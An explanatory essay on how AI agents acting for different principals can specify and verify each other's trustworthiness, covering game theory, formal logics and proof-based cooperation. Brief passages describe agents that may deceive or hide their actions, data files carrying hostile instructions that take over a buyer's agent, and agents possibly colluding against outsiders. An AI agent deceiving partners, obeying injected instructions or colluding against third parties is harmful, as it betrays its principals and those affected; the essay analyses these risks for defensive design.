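# Specifying and verifying trustworthiness between AI agents

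## Why machines that would gain from cooperating may distrust each other

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by repeatedly planning a step, acting with its tools and observing the result. Many now run on large language models. Each acts for a principal, the person or organisation that can instruct or change it. Two agents with different principals may refuse to cooperate even when both would gain, because neither can tell whether the other will keep its side of the agreement. Researchers study when one agent has good reason to rely on another (its partner), what would count as evidence that the partner is trustworthy, and how machines might supply that evidence to each other. They draw on game theory, computer security and the philosophy of trust.

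Fraud rings move between banks, so a bank that sees only its own payments misses patterns that several banks together would catch. In a 2025 trial run by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved their detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data, according to Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. If two banks each gave this work to an agent, each agent could send the other bank its best patterns or stale ones. Good patterns would reveal something about a bank's customers and methods to a competitor, and a bank could use the patterns it received even if it sent nothing of value. Each agent would therefore have a reason to hold back its best patterns.

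Agents can also do badly when they split a job, even if their goals nearly coincide. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) describe two agents that each supply one part of a service, at a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse part. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus of 4 for supplying the lower-quality part, or 2 if they tie. If both supply 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, the other then does best by dropping to 5, and the undercutting continues until both supply 0 and get 2 each. This is the game's only equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither agent gains by changing alone.

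### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard model of the banks' problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate (send good patterns) or defect (send useless ones) without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

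If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Defecting gives A 1 more in both cases, so it is the dominant strategy, and A doesn't need to predict what B will do. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 0 each, although both would prefer the 2 each they would get by cooperating.

Machines can have reason to distrust each other even when they are well engineered and none is malicious. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two charitable funds, each with $10,000 left to give away. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, whoever spends it, and each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both give to the climate, each fund gets 40,000 units; if both clean streets, each gets 30,000. If only one gives to the climate, it gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000. Cleaning streets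 is better for each fund whatever the other does, so an agent that serves its own fund perfectly will choose it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) calls the fit between an agent and its own principal a "vertical" problem and the fit among several principals a "horizontal" one. Aligning each agent better with its owner does not solve the horizontal problem.

Dafoe and colleagues point out that better understanding and communication do not change the incentive to defect, because both players already know everything about the game. A conditional commitment would help, in which one player binds itself to cooperate if and only if the other does. The other player then gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it cooperates.

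But the other player has to believe that the commitment is binding. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect software agents to earn little trust by default, from people or from each other, because such agents may be able to persuade, deceive and hide what they do, and their owners can deploy them from anywhere and delete them afterwards. This is only a forecast, but the reasoning seems sound, since a deleted agent has no reputation to lose.

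### When relying on a partner pays

Many dealings are simpler than the Prisoner's Dilemma, because only one side takes the risk. For example, a purchasing agent may pay in advance and then depend on the supplier's agent to ship the goods. Software from the company Pactum already negotiates with suppliers on behalf of Walmart, within limits that Walmart sets, although Reid and colleagues note that humans still negotiate for the suppliers.

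Say that relying on the partner pays 2 if it honours the deal and −1 if it does not, while abstaining pays 0. If the partner honours the deal with probability *p*, the expected payoff of relying is

2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1,

which is positive only when *p* exceeds 1/3. So quite modest confidence can be enough. How much an agent needs depends on the stakes: with a gain of *G* and a loss of *L*, the threshold is *L*/(*G* + *L*). Economists study a version called the trust game, in which a first player may hand over $10, the sum triples on the way, and the second player may return any part of the $30. If an honest partner returns $15, the first player stands to gain 5 or lose 10, and should send the money only if the chance of honesty exceeds 2/3. With a gain of 2 and a loss of 98, the threshold is 98%.

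Textbook theory predicts that the second player will keep everything and that the first, foreseeing this, will send nothing. But people in experiments generally send and return money. Conitzer and Oesterheld suggest that people may do so because they worry about meeting their partner again or feel that keeping the money is wrong, but a program need not have either motive.

The 1/3 threshold does not carry over directly to the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent whose partner cooperates with probability *p* expects 3*p* − 1 from cooperating and 3*p* from defecting, so defection is better even if the partner is certain to cooperate. Cooperation can be better only if the partner's behaviour depends on the agent's own. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability *p* if the agent cooperates and with probability *q* if the agent defects. Cooperation is then better when 3*p* − 1 is greater than 3*q*,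 or equivalently when *p* − *q* exceeds 1/3. The agent therefore needs grounds for believing both that the partner reliably cooperates with cooperators and that it cooperates noticeably less often with defectors.

An agent in doubt can pay to check. In the one-sided deal, a perfect check is worth 2*p* to an agent that would otherwise abstain and 1 − *p* to one that would otherwise rely. The check is worth most at the threshold, 2/3 of a unit, and less as the agent becomes more confident either way. This is why *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) can treat the coins an agent spends on checking teammates as a measure of its trust.

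### Trust, trustworthiness and warranted trust

The probability *p* can mean either the partner's real chance of honouring the deal or the probability the relying agent acts on. Because these can differ, three terms are useful. Trust is an agent's willingness to act in a way that benefits it only if another agent behaves as expected. An agent is trustworthy if it will do what its partner relies on it to do. Warranted trust is trust based on evidence that the partner is trustworthy.

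Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, make much the same distinctions about people's trust in AI systems. They add that trust always concerns a particular contract, which should be explicit. For example, a supplier's agent may be reliable about delivery dates but bad at keeping prices confidential. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) similarly treats trustworthiness as the capability to fulfil explicit, predefined commitments in a given context, though philosophers disagree about what trustworthiness between people consists in.

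An agent can be trusted without being trustworthy, or trustworthy without being trusted, and trust in a trustworthy agent can still be unwarranted. In the first case, a purchasing agent may send a deposit to a supplier's agent that takes the money and ships nothing. In the second, the supplier's agent would have shipped every time, but it went into service yesterday and has no record, so the buyer declines and both lose the deal. In the third, the deal goes through, but the buyer relied on an honest supplier only because its messages were well written. A large budget may produce both good presentation and good conduct, but the presentation does not cause the conduct.

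Jacovi and colleagues offer a test for distinguishing warranted trust from trust that is correct only by luck. The tester measures trust in a system, secretly makes the system worse or better, and measures trust again. If trust does not change, the system's trustworthiness did not cause it. This experiment should be easy to run between software agents, since a tester can substitute a dishonest program that sends the same well-written messages and count how many buyers still pay.

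Even warranted trust can end badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust that is warranted because it rests on good evidence from trust that is warranted because the trusted party is in fact trustworthy. An agent can have good evidence for trusting a partner that is not trustworthy, as when the partner has made a thousand honest deliveries and then makes its first dishonest one. The same entry observes that trust would be unnecessary if there were a guarantee.

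### Five claims behind a verified partner

Evidence about a partner can come from its record, reports from others, or verification. Verification is any procedure, from testing to mathematical proof, that gives grounds to believe an agent meets a specification, which is an exact statement of what the agent must and must not do. Verification is attractive for strangers because it needs no shared history, but it warrants trust only if five claims all hold.

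1. The specification covers what the relying agent needs. Two companies' systems may both have a field named "deadline" or "authorised" and attach different meanings to it. Reid and colleagues call this a silent failure, since each agent acts on its own interpretation and nothing raises an alarm.
2. The program meets the specification. Tests support this only if the test cases resemble the real ones and the score measures what the contract promises, two of the assumptions that Jacovi and colleagues list behind any evaluation. Inspection is harder than with ordinary software: learned models, as Schneier (2025), in *AI and Trust*, remarks, do not have source code in the same way.
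3. That program is the one running. Hammond and colleagues warn that a company might claim to run one kind of agent while using another. Attestation, a signed statement by hardware that a particular program is loaded, is the main technical answer.
4. The program stays unchanged. Its owner can update it an hour after the inspection, and some agents acquire new tools and channels while they run.
5. The assumptions about hardware and surroundings are true. A proof may take for granted that the chip computes correctly, that the sensors report accurately and that incoming messages contain no hostile instructions. Schneier notes that current models cannot reliably tell legitimate data from malicious commands, so the assumption about messages is an especially weak one.

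Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. For example, a flawless proof about one program is useless to a partner dealing with a different program.

The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a rule called the union bound. If each of the five claims has at most a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is at most 5%. The bound holds even if the failures are not independent, which matters here because one careless owner could easily cause several. If they were independent, the limit would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, which is only slightly lower.

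A partner that honours the deal at least 95% of the time is well above the 1/3 threshold. By the general formula, 95% is enough whenever the possible loss is less than 19 times the gain, so an agent that stands to gain 2 could risk losing anything below 38. A single badly supported claim can remove this assurance. If four claims each fail 1% of the time and the claim about which program is running fails 70% of the time, the overall chance of failure could be as high as 74%. That leaves an assured reliability of only 26%, which is below the 1/3 needed for even the small deal.

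The 1% figures are only illustrative, but even a measured failure rate could mislead if it came from ordinary deals. Hammond and colleagues observe that assurance about day-to-day performance may not extend to high-stakes situations, where the pressure to defect can be extreme. An owner who plans to swap the program will do it when the swap gains the most. A program that fails in 1% of ordinary deals could therefore be almost certain to fail in a high-stakes one, so the bound needs the failure rate for deals of that size.

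### Who posed the problem, and what machines can do that people cannot

Computer scientists have long studied cooperation among machines, but much of the early work gave all the machines the same goal. Two papers from the end of 2020 gave more attention to agents with different interests. One of them, *Artificial Intelligence & Cooperation*, is a short paper published in November by the Computing Community Consortium, which develops research agendas for American computer science. Hunter (2020), in *CCC Quadrennial Papers*, announced it as an argument for research on AI and people working together, which is its main concern. But Bertino, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2020) also ask in the paper how systems of AIs can come to cooperate, consider self-interested agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and distinguish intrinsic trust from trust that an agent can only earn over time.

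A month later Dafoe and colleagues outlined a research field on cooperation in AI. They counted citations and found that around 10–15% of machine learning papers' references on multi-agent topics were to games of pure conflict, such as chess and go, compared with 2% for economics papers. Trust hardly comes up in such games. They also expected machines to cooperate differently from humans, communicating faster and adhering more closely to rational decision-making. By 2025 the emphasis had moved toward danger, and Hammond and colleagues listed commitment and trust among seven factors that make groups of agents risky.

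Machines do have some ways of earning trust that people lack. A partner can read a program's code directly, whereas a person can only describe an intention. The theory of program equilibrium studies which sets of mutually readable programs are stable. Machines can also deliberately erase what they have learned. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a system that credibly commits to erasing any private information it receives, a promise that no person or organisation can reliably keep.

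Agents can also be copied, so an agent may face a duplicate, or a near-duplicate with the same training, and can then expect it to choose as the agent itself does. Whether this gives the agent a reason to cooperate is disputed. It should cooperate according to evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it indicates about the world, but defect according to causal decision theory, which counts only what the act causes. Such encounters are plausible, since Reid and colleagues think it likely that companies dealing with each other will use the same commercial models.

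An agent can also simulate its partner by running the partner's program beforehand to see what it does. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, suggest that this could make trust easier to establish. In the trust game, an agent that has just received $30 may be unable to tell whether the money is real or part of the first player's simulation. That possibility gives the agent a reason to return a good share, because the first player will send real money only if the simulated agent does so.

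Finally, machines can bind themselves. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a kind of disarmament in which two agents take turns giving up options, for instance by committing lines of code that rule out certain strategies. Each agent checks the other's last step before taking its own. But an agent that can make binding promises can also make binding threats, and Hammond and colleagues expect this to make extortion easier.

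Most of this remains theory. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that mutual transparency between agents "has yet to find practical applications", and that nobody had studied the simulation results among real-world strategic agents. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues described very little transparency when agents from different companies interact. In their account, neither company can inspect the design, configuration or running state of the other's agent, and each keeps its own logs. Once an agent has made a binding commitment or handed over data, its owner cannot undo that alone.

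## What a specification of trustworthiness must say

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, LeClair and colleagues, 2023) treats writing a specification as a separate task that comes before verification. Between two agents, the task is to replace the word "trustworthy" with conditions that a program either meets or fails. Most accounts of trustworthiness describe people, so applying one to agents requires working out what a programmer would have to write down.

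### What makes a partner trustworthy

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) condenses many earlier proposals into three factors. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the trusting party for reasons other than profit. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable. The paper adds that predictability is not enough for trust. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict the punishment, so they keep bad news to themselves.

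A specification for a machine states ability as a list of tasks with a required success rate for each, and integrity as the principles themselves, which the partner has to read and accept. It must state benevolence as a number. Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma counts each unit of its partner's payoff as *w* units of its own. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 + 2*w* and defecting 3 − *w*. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth −1 + 3*w* and defecting 0. In both cases, cooperating is better when *w* exceeds 1/3. A programmer can therefore specify benevolence, at least where the payoffs are known. But such an agent also keeps cooperating with a partner that always defects, and a partner that cannot read the program has no direct way to find out *w*.

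Russell Hardin's account of trustworthiness does not require benevolence. In his 2002 book *Trust and Trustworthiness*, as quoted by InterPARES Trust, people are trustworthy when they value continuing a relationship and therefore have their own reasons to take the other side's interests into account. Hardin calls this encapsulated interest. A specification based on this account would have to state what future business with the partner is worth to the agent or its owner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of an employer who treats the women who work for him reasonably well, but only because he wants to keep them around for his sexual fantasies. He values the relationship, yet he ignores an interest of theirs without their knowing. A wish to continue the relationship protects only those interests whose neglect the partner would notice. A supplier's agent could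 likewise serve a customer well while secretly copying its files.

The philosopher Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trust from mere reliance. We can rely on someone because of their habits or fears, but when we trust them we rely on their good will. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and if he had slept in one day they would have been disappointed but not betrayed. Even perfect reliability can therefore fall short of trustworthiness. Trust also gives the other person discretion. A parent who sends a child to post a letter trusts the child to bring it home if the mailbox is sealed. But a babysitter who paints the nursery purple has exceeded what the parents entrusted to her, even if she means well. A programmer following Baier would have to specify what the agent is looking after and how far it may use its own judgement.

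By Baier's standard, most dealings between machines are probably reliance, not trust. That may matter little to a buyer who only wants the goods. The same encyclopedia reports that her critics also doubt that good will is necessary, since people trust strangers without assuming it. The philosopher Katherine Hawley holds instead that keeping one's commitments is enough to be trustworthy, whatever the motive. Her account suits machines best, because a programmer can write a commitment down and a partner can sometimes check it. Andrew Kirton offers a counterexample to it. After a ship sank, the rescuers kept their commitment to save the officers first, although the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. An enlisted man struggling in the water felt betrayed. A seller's motives may still matter to a buyer as evidence of what the seller will do in situations the commitment does not cover.

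*Principles of Trust for MAS. Cognitive Anatomy, Social Importance, and Quantification* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 1998) was written about artificial agents in multi-agent systems (MAS). It describes trust as a mental state made up of beliefs and goals, and as a bet that carries risk. On this approach, part of a specification must describe the trusting agent, which needs an explicit goal and explicit beliefs about what its partner can and will do.

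### Three ways of making trust formal

Event-B is a method for modelling a system in stages, with a proof at each stage that the more detailed model respects the simpler one. A model has variables, which record the state of the system, and events, which change it. Each event has guards, conditions that must hold before it can happen. The modeller also lists invariants, statements that must remain true after every event. Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah (2023), in *Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B*, apply the method to a user who wants a driverless vehicle to deliver 5 kg of groceries. An event named *trust* adds the triple (user, vehicle, task) to a list, and the conditions for it become stricter in three stages:

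1. The vehicle is able to do the task.
2. The user also knows the vehicle's abilities.
3. The vehicle has also publicly committed itself to doing the task for this user.

Ability here means being able to do the task now, because a vehicle with a perfect record may have a low battery, and a fully charged one nearby may already be committed to someone else. The model has two invariants: no user trusts itself with a task, and for every user and task there is some vehicle or group of vehicles that the user can trust. The software tool Rodin proved automatically that the event preserves both.

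These requirements apply only to the model's records. A vehicle joins the list only if those records mark it as able and committed, but commitment is a single true-or-false entry, and nothing in the model stops a vehicle from announcing a delivery and driving somewhere else. The second invariant also suits an established fleet better than a group of vehicles that have never met, because a newcomer that does not yet trust anyone violates it.

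*Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) turns the belief-and-goal theory into a logic for games in which chance plays a part. It separates competence trust (the partner is able to do the task) from disposition trust (the partner is willing). To calculate either one, the trusting agent assigns a probability to every history of play that fits what it has observed, then works out the chance that the task gets done for each history. For competence, it assumes the most favourable intention open to the partner, and for disposition, the least favourable intention that the partner might actually adopt. The degree of trust is the average of these chances, weighted by the probabilities of the histories.

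The running example is a variant of the trust game. Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If she invests with him, the $15 becomes $40, and Bob either shares it equally or keeps it all. Bob is always able to share, so Alice's competence trust in his sharing is 1. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that past events have left sharing as Bob's only possible intention, and a 20% chance that they have left keeping as his only one. Her disposition trust is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. She gains $10 if he shares and loses $10 if he doesn't, so the threshold is 1/2 and she should invest. The definition is pessimistic because a history contributes nothing to her trust if keeping the money is among the intentions Bob might adopt after it, however unlikely.

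Huang and colleagues prove that the general checking problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can settle every formula for every system. They also find restricted versions that an algorithm can settle, some of them efficiently. For agents that meet as strangers, the more serious problem is that checking disposition trust requires the partner's possible intentions as input, and the trusting agent usually cannot observe them. Huang and colleagues discuss using the trusting agent's own expectations instead, but the result is then only as accurate as those expectations.

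Promise theory does not refer to a partner's internal workings. It dates from 2004 and grew out of CFEngine, a system of autonomous agents for managing data centres. Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, states its basic rule: "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself." One agent makes an offer, and another receives only the part it accepts. If a seller offers hourly figures and the buyer accepts daily ones, the buyer gets daily ones. Burgess also holds that guarantees are impossible, so an agent that relies on a promise is responsible for having a second supplier. This is harsh on a buyer with only one possible supplier. But the basic rule is a useful test for any specification, because it requires each clause to name an agent that controls the conduct in question.

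### Faults in the specification itself

A specification can be faulty even if no one violates it. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur et al., 2022) collects ten open problems from a British workshop on autonomous systems. It mainly concerns people's trust in cars, drones and robots, but several of the problems apply equally to trust between machines.

Unstated assumptions make specifications hard to write. In one example, engineers specify that a warehouse robot must never hit a wall and use a program to construct a controller that meets this specification. The program reports that no such controller exists, because a wall might move and hit the robot. A human reader would assume that walls don't move, but the specification leaves this out. Leaving out detail can also make a checker raise false alarms. Engineers needed a much more complex specification to get rid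 of one such alarm for a medical infusion pump.

Rules written for people are also hard to turn into specifications. The UK Highway Code's instruction for moving back after overtaking is "as soon as you can but do not cut in", and learners need practice and a test before they interpret this the same way. The code also has a rule against pulling out in a way that makes another driver slow down. Whether a car follows this rule depends partly on what the other driver does, so the specification has to include assumptions about other road users.

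Even a clear specification can contain conflicting demands. A self-driving car in a crowded market square would be safest if it waited until everyone had gone, but then it would be useless. Some definitions of fairness contradict each other, so no system can satisfy them all. A specification can also become wrong as the system, its surroundings or people's expectations change.

### A data sale, clause by clause

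Suppose a buyer's agent orders a data set from a seller's agent, pays in advance and wants to be the only customer to have it. The buyer's only terms are that the seller's agent deliver the data within 24 hours of payment and not resell it.

To make this exact, the agents first need statements that are true or false in each hour. Let *paid* be true in the hour the payment arrives. Let *delivered* be true once a complete file has reached the buyer, and let *genuine* be true if its records are real. Let *resold* become true when the seller gives a copy to anyone else, and stay true from then on. These definitions cover invented records and copies given away free, which the English wording did not mention.

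The agents then need a way to talk about time. The logic PCTL*, which Huang and colleagues extend, has an operator ○ for "at the next step" and another for "until", from which one can define ◇ ("at some point") and □ ("always"). It has no clock, but one step can stand for one hour. "Delivered within two hours" is then

*delivered* ∨ ○(*delivered* ∨ ○*delivered*),

where ∨ means "or". Continuing the pattern to 24 steps gives "within 24 hours", abbreviated here to ◇≤24. The expression P≥0.98[…] means that whatever is in the brackets happens with probability at least 0.98, ¬ means "not", and ∀ means "on every possible course of events".

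| Clause | Formula | Can the buyer observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| On time | ∀□(*paid* → P≥0.98[◇≤24 *delivered*]) | Yes. The file has arrived by the deadline or it has not. |
| Genuine | ∀□(*paid* → P≥0.98[□(*delivered* → *genuine*)]) | In part. The buyer can compare a sample with other sources. |
| Not resold | ∀□(*paid* → P≥0.99[□¬*resold*]) | No. A copy may turn up, but the buyer cannot see that none exists. |

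The last clause requires that whenever payment arrives, there is at least a 99% chance that the seller never gives the data to anyone else. The three permitted failure rates are 2%, 2% and 1%, so by the union bound, the chance that the sale goes wrong in any of these ways is at most 5%.

The position of the probability operator matters because it determines the point from which the risk is measured. Suppose the last clause were only P≥0.99[□¬*resold*], measured from the buyer's first enquiry. If one enquiry in ten led to a payment, and the seller resold the data after one payment in ten, resale would follow 1% of enquiries and the seller would pass, even though every buyer who paid would face a 10% risk of resale.

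Observing an outcome also reveals little about its probability, since one punctual delivery is compatible with almost any success rate. A buyer would need about 150 in a row to rule out, at the usual 5% level, a seller that is on time less than 98% of the time. With resale, the buyer cannot even count successes, because the clause has no end date and the seller never finishes complying. Limiting the clause to a year would fix that, but resales during the year would still be hidden. Nearly every seller is able to refrain from reselling, so competence trust is close to 1 for all of them and barely helps the buyer choose. The choice depends almost entirely on disposition, which the buyer cannot see.

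If the network might fail for a whole day, no seller can guarantee the delivery that the first clause requires. The agents could excuse late delivery during an outage, but then they would have to agree on what counts as an outage and who reports it.

### Keeping the letter and defeating the purpose

A seller could comply with all three clauses, train a forecasting model on the data and sell the forecasts. Nobody else receives a copy, so *resold* remains false, yet the buyer's rivals get much of what the buyer paid to keep to itself. The buyer could demand instead that nobody else benefit from anything the seller learned from the data. This demand is closer to the buyer's purpose but even harder to check, and a seller would violate it by using its experience to do the next customer's job better.

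A good partner can also fail the specification. Suppose the buyer's server rejects the file an hour before the deadline. The seller could put the file on an unprotected public server that the buyer can reach, which arguably meets the deadline but exposes the data. Or it could ask the buyer what to do and miss the deadline while it waits for an answer. Most buyers would prefer that the seller wait, but waiting violates the first clause, which requires delivery by the deadline.

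Conditional promises can fail to produce cooperation even when both agents keep them. Suppose two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma each promise to cooperate only if the other does. An agent that always defects keeps this promise, because it never cooperates. Strengthening the promise to "if and only if" rules out defecting on a cooperator, but mutual cooperation and mutual defection both still satisfy the two promises. If each agent also waits to see the other's move before making its own, neither ever moves. In Burgess's terms, a conditional promise is incomplete until some agent promises to supply the condition, and here each agent's condition is the other's conditional promise. One agent could break this circular dependency by cooperating unconditionally, but it would risk a payoff of −1. A specification meant to produce cooperation must therefore state how cooperation starts.

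### Trustworthy to whom?

Suppose the seller's agent is honest and on its own would resell the data in only 0.5% of sales, but its owner can overrule it and does so in 5%. The chance of resale can then be as high as 5.5%, and the agent fails a clause that allows 1%. Under the rule that no agent can promise for another, the agent could promise only "I will not resell unless my owner tells me to". Burgess's notation can express a promise to follow a third party's orders, and an honest agent would disclose any such promise. The buyer also needs a promise from the owner, or a limit on what the owner can order.

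An agent that refused such orders would be more reliable for the buyer but less reliable for its owner, who may have good reasons to want the ability to stop it. The philosopher Karen Jones, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly argues that when two people count on someone to do incompatible things, being trustworthy to one requires being untrustworthy to the other. A programmer therefore cannot specify trustworthiness without stating to whom the agent should be trustworthy and for what.

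The data might also be medical records from patients who never agreed to the sale. A seller who delivers them on time, unaltered and to nobody else is fully trustworthy to the buyer but harms the patients. Baier observed that conspiracy thrives on trust as much as fellowship does. Mayer and colleagues suggest that an employee whose manager favours her at others' expense may wonder how long it will be before the manager betrays her too. This worry is weaker with software, since a program can follow a rule that protects only its contract partners.

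Neither the buyer nor the seller gains by adding a clause to protect the patients, so the clause has to come from someone else, such as a principal or a regulator. But Reid and colleagues warn that when agents of different organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can address. The example shows that checking an agent against its partner's specification gives outsiders no assurance. Experiments are needed to find out whether present agents do collude against outsiders.

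### Can a finite specification be enough?

One could conclude that no finite specification captures trustworthiness. The main premise, from Baier's essay, is that people can write terms only for contingencies they imagine. A householder would not think to make a plumber promise not to plant explosives, and could not list the acceptable ways of clearing a drain unless they were a competent plumber. Trustworthy people act sensibly in situations nobody foresaw. Any list of requirements will leave out some of these situations, so an agent could meet every requirement and still let its partner down.

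A short sentence such as "Never resell the data" covers infinitely many situations, so finite length is not really the obstacle. "Always do what the buyer would want" is just as short and covers everything, but applying it takes the judgement that the specification was meant to replace. The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that a specification another agent can check will not cover everything that agent cares about.

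One reply is that partners need to specify only the dealings at hand. A user may trust a vehicle to carry 5 kg of groceries but not a passenger. Baier herself says contracts let strangers trust one another at little risk because the terms are explicit. Such a specification can be enough even if it doesn't cover every event. Suppose something unforeseen happens in 10% of data sales, and the buyer assumes that all of these go badly. Adding the 5% from the three clauses brings the failure rate to at most 15%, so reliability is at least 85%. That is enough whenever the possible loss is less than about 5.7 times the gain.

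The weakness of the reply is that a small deal can give access to much more than the deal covers. A data file might contain hostile instructions that take over the buyer's agent, just as a plumber hired to clear a drain can damage the rest of the house. Adding a clause for every such danger would bring back the original problem. It is better to limit what the partner can reach, for instance by opening the file on an isolated machine, so that the loss stays small even if the partner does something nobody thought of. This works for a sale of data, but much less well when one agent hands over a year of purchasing to another, because the second agent needs wide access and discretion to do the job at all.

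## Cooperation by proof from each other's source code

Two agents that each promise to cooperate if and only if the other does can both keep their promises by defecting. If the agents are programs that can read each other's source code, each can act on a proof about what the other will do, which is stronger than a promise. Open-source game theory studies such programs and assumes that the code each program reads is the code the other runs.

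### Choosing a program instead of a move

In the program version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. A referee gives each program the other's source code as text, and each program then outputs "cooperate" or "defect". The payoffs stay the same, but a player's choice of program can affect what the other's program does. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

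The simplest cooperative program cooperates if its partner's source code is identical to its own, character for character, and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot and credit Howard and McAfee with having the idea before Tennenholtz. A program can make this comparison because quining, a standard programming trick, lets it reconstruct its own source code.

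If both players submit CliqueBot, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits a different program, the other player's CliqueBot defects, and the player who deviated gets 0 or −1. Neither player can gain by deviating, so the pair is a program equilibrium. It produces cooperation in a single meeting without reputation or enforcement.

This cooperation fails if the two programs' texts differ by even one character. If player B adds a space to a comment, the program runs exactly as before, but both programs detect the difference and defect, so both players get 0. Two CliqueBots written in different programming languages would also defect against each other. An author could add a list of other approved texts, but it would cover only programs the author already knew about. Two companies that had never dealt with each other would have to agree on a text before their agents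 could cooperate.

### Cooperating only after a proof

DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") bases its choice on what its partner does rather than on how the partner's code is written. Given the partner's source code, it checks whether any text within a fixed limit of *k* characters is a valid proof that the partner cooperates with DupocBot. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The check is mechanical because a proof is a finite series of steps from fixed axioms, usually those of Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the whole numbers. PA can describe programs once they are encoded as numbers.

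Against CooperateBot, which ignores its partner's code and always cooperates, DupocBot finds a short proof that its partner cooperates, so it cooperates too, unless *k* is too small for the proof to fit. Against DefectBot, which always defects, DupocBot's search fails and it defects, because PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements about programs. Soundness also means that nobody can exploit DupocBot. It cooperates only after proving that its partner cooperates too, so it never gets −1.

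DupocBot cooperates with certainty if it can prove that the agent will cooperate, and it never cooperates with a defector. The agent's choice therefore changes DupocBot's probability of cooperating by 1, far more than the 1/3 needed to make cooperation worthwhile.

Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough. This is not obvious, because each cooperates only after finding a proof that the other cooperates, so each would seem to wait for the other until both budgets run out. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two programs would do. Around 95% predicted defection.

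### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write ⊢ φ for "PA proves φ", and □φ for the arithmetical sentence "there is a proof of φ in PA". The theorem is:

If ⊢ (□φ → φ), then ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if φ is provable in PA, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. For example, when φ is 0 = 1, proving this implication amounts to proving that PA is consistent, which Gödel showed PA cannot do unless it is inconsistent.

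PA can prove the implication for two DupocBots because of how the programs work. Barasz and colleagues give the derivation for programs with no limit on proof length and credit it to Vladimir Slepnev. Let *A* be "the first copy cooperates with the second" and *B* be "the second copy cooperates with the first".

1. ⊢ □*A* → *B*. If there is a proof that the first copy cooperates, the second copy finds it and cooperates. This follows from the second copy's code.
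2. ⊢ □*B* → *A*, for the same reason with the copies exchanged.
3. ⊢ (□*A* ∧ □*B*) → (*A* ∧ *B*), by combining lines 1 and 2.
4. ⊢ □(*A* ∧ *B*) → (□*A* ∧ □*B*), because a proof of two statements together yields a proof of each.
5. ⊢ □(*A* ∧ *B*) → (*A* ∧ *B*), from lines 3 and 4.
6. ⊢ *A* ∧ *B*, by Löb's theorem with *A* ∧ *B* as φ.

So both copies find a proof of mutual cooperation, and both cooperate. The pair is also a program equilibrium, since each player gets 2 and DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. The derivation doesn't require the two texts to be identical, so it also works for versions in different programming languages.

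The proof of Löb's theorem shows why the theorem avoids the infinite regress rather than hiding it. Let *M* be "both copies cooperate". A standard construction in logic produces a sentence Ψ that PA can prove equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then *M*". The following argument then works within PA.

1. Suppose Ψ is provable. Then it is also provable that Ψ is provable, because PA can verify the proof.
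2. Ψ is equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then *M*". Both Ψ and its condition are provable on this supposition, so *M* is provable too.
3. If *M* is provable, the programs find the proof and cooperate, so *M* is true. Therefore, if Ψ is provable, then *M*.
4. The conclusion of line 3 is Ψ itself, so PA has now proved Ψ without any supposition.
5. Ψ is therefore provable, and by line 3, *M* is true.

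This argument is finite because a proof search examines texts, including the argument above written out formally, instead of running the partner's program. If each program had to run the other, there would be an infinite regress.

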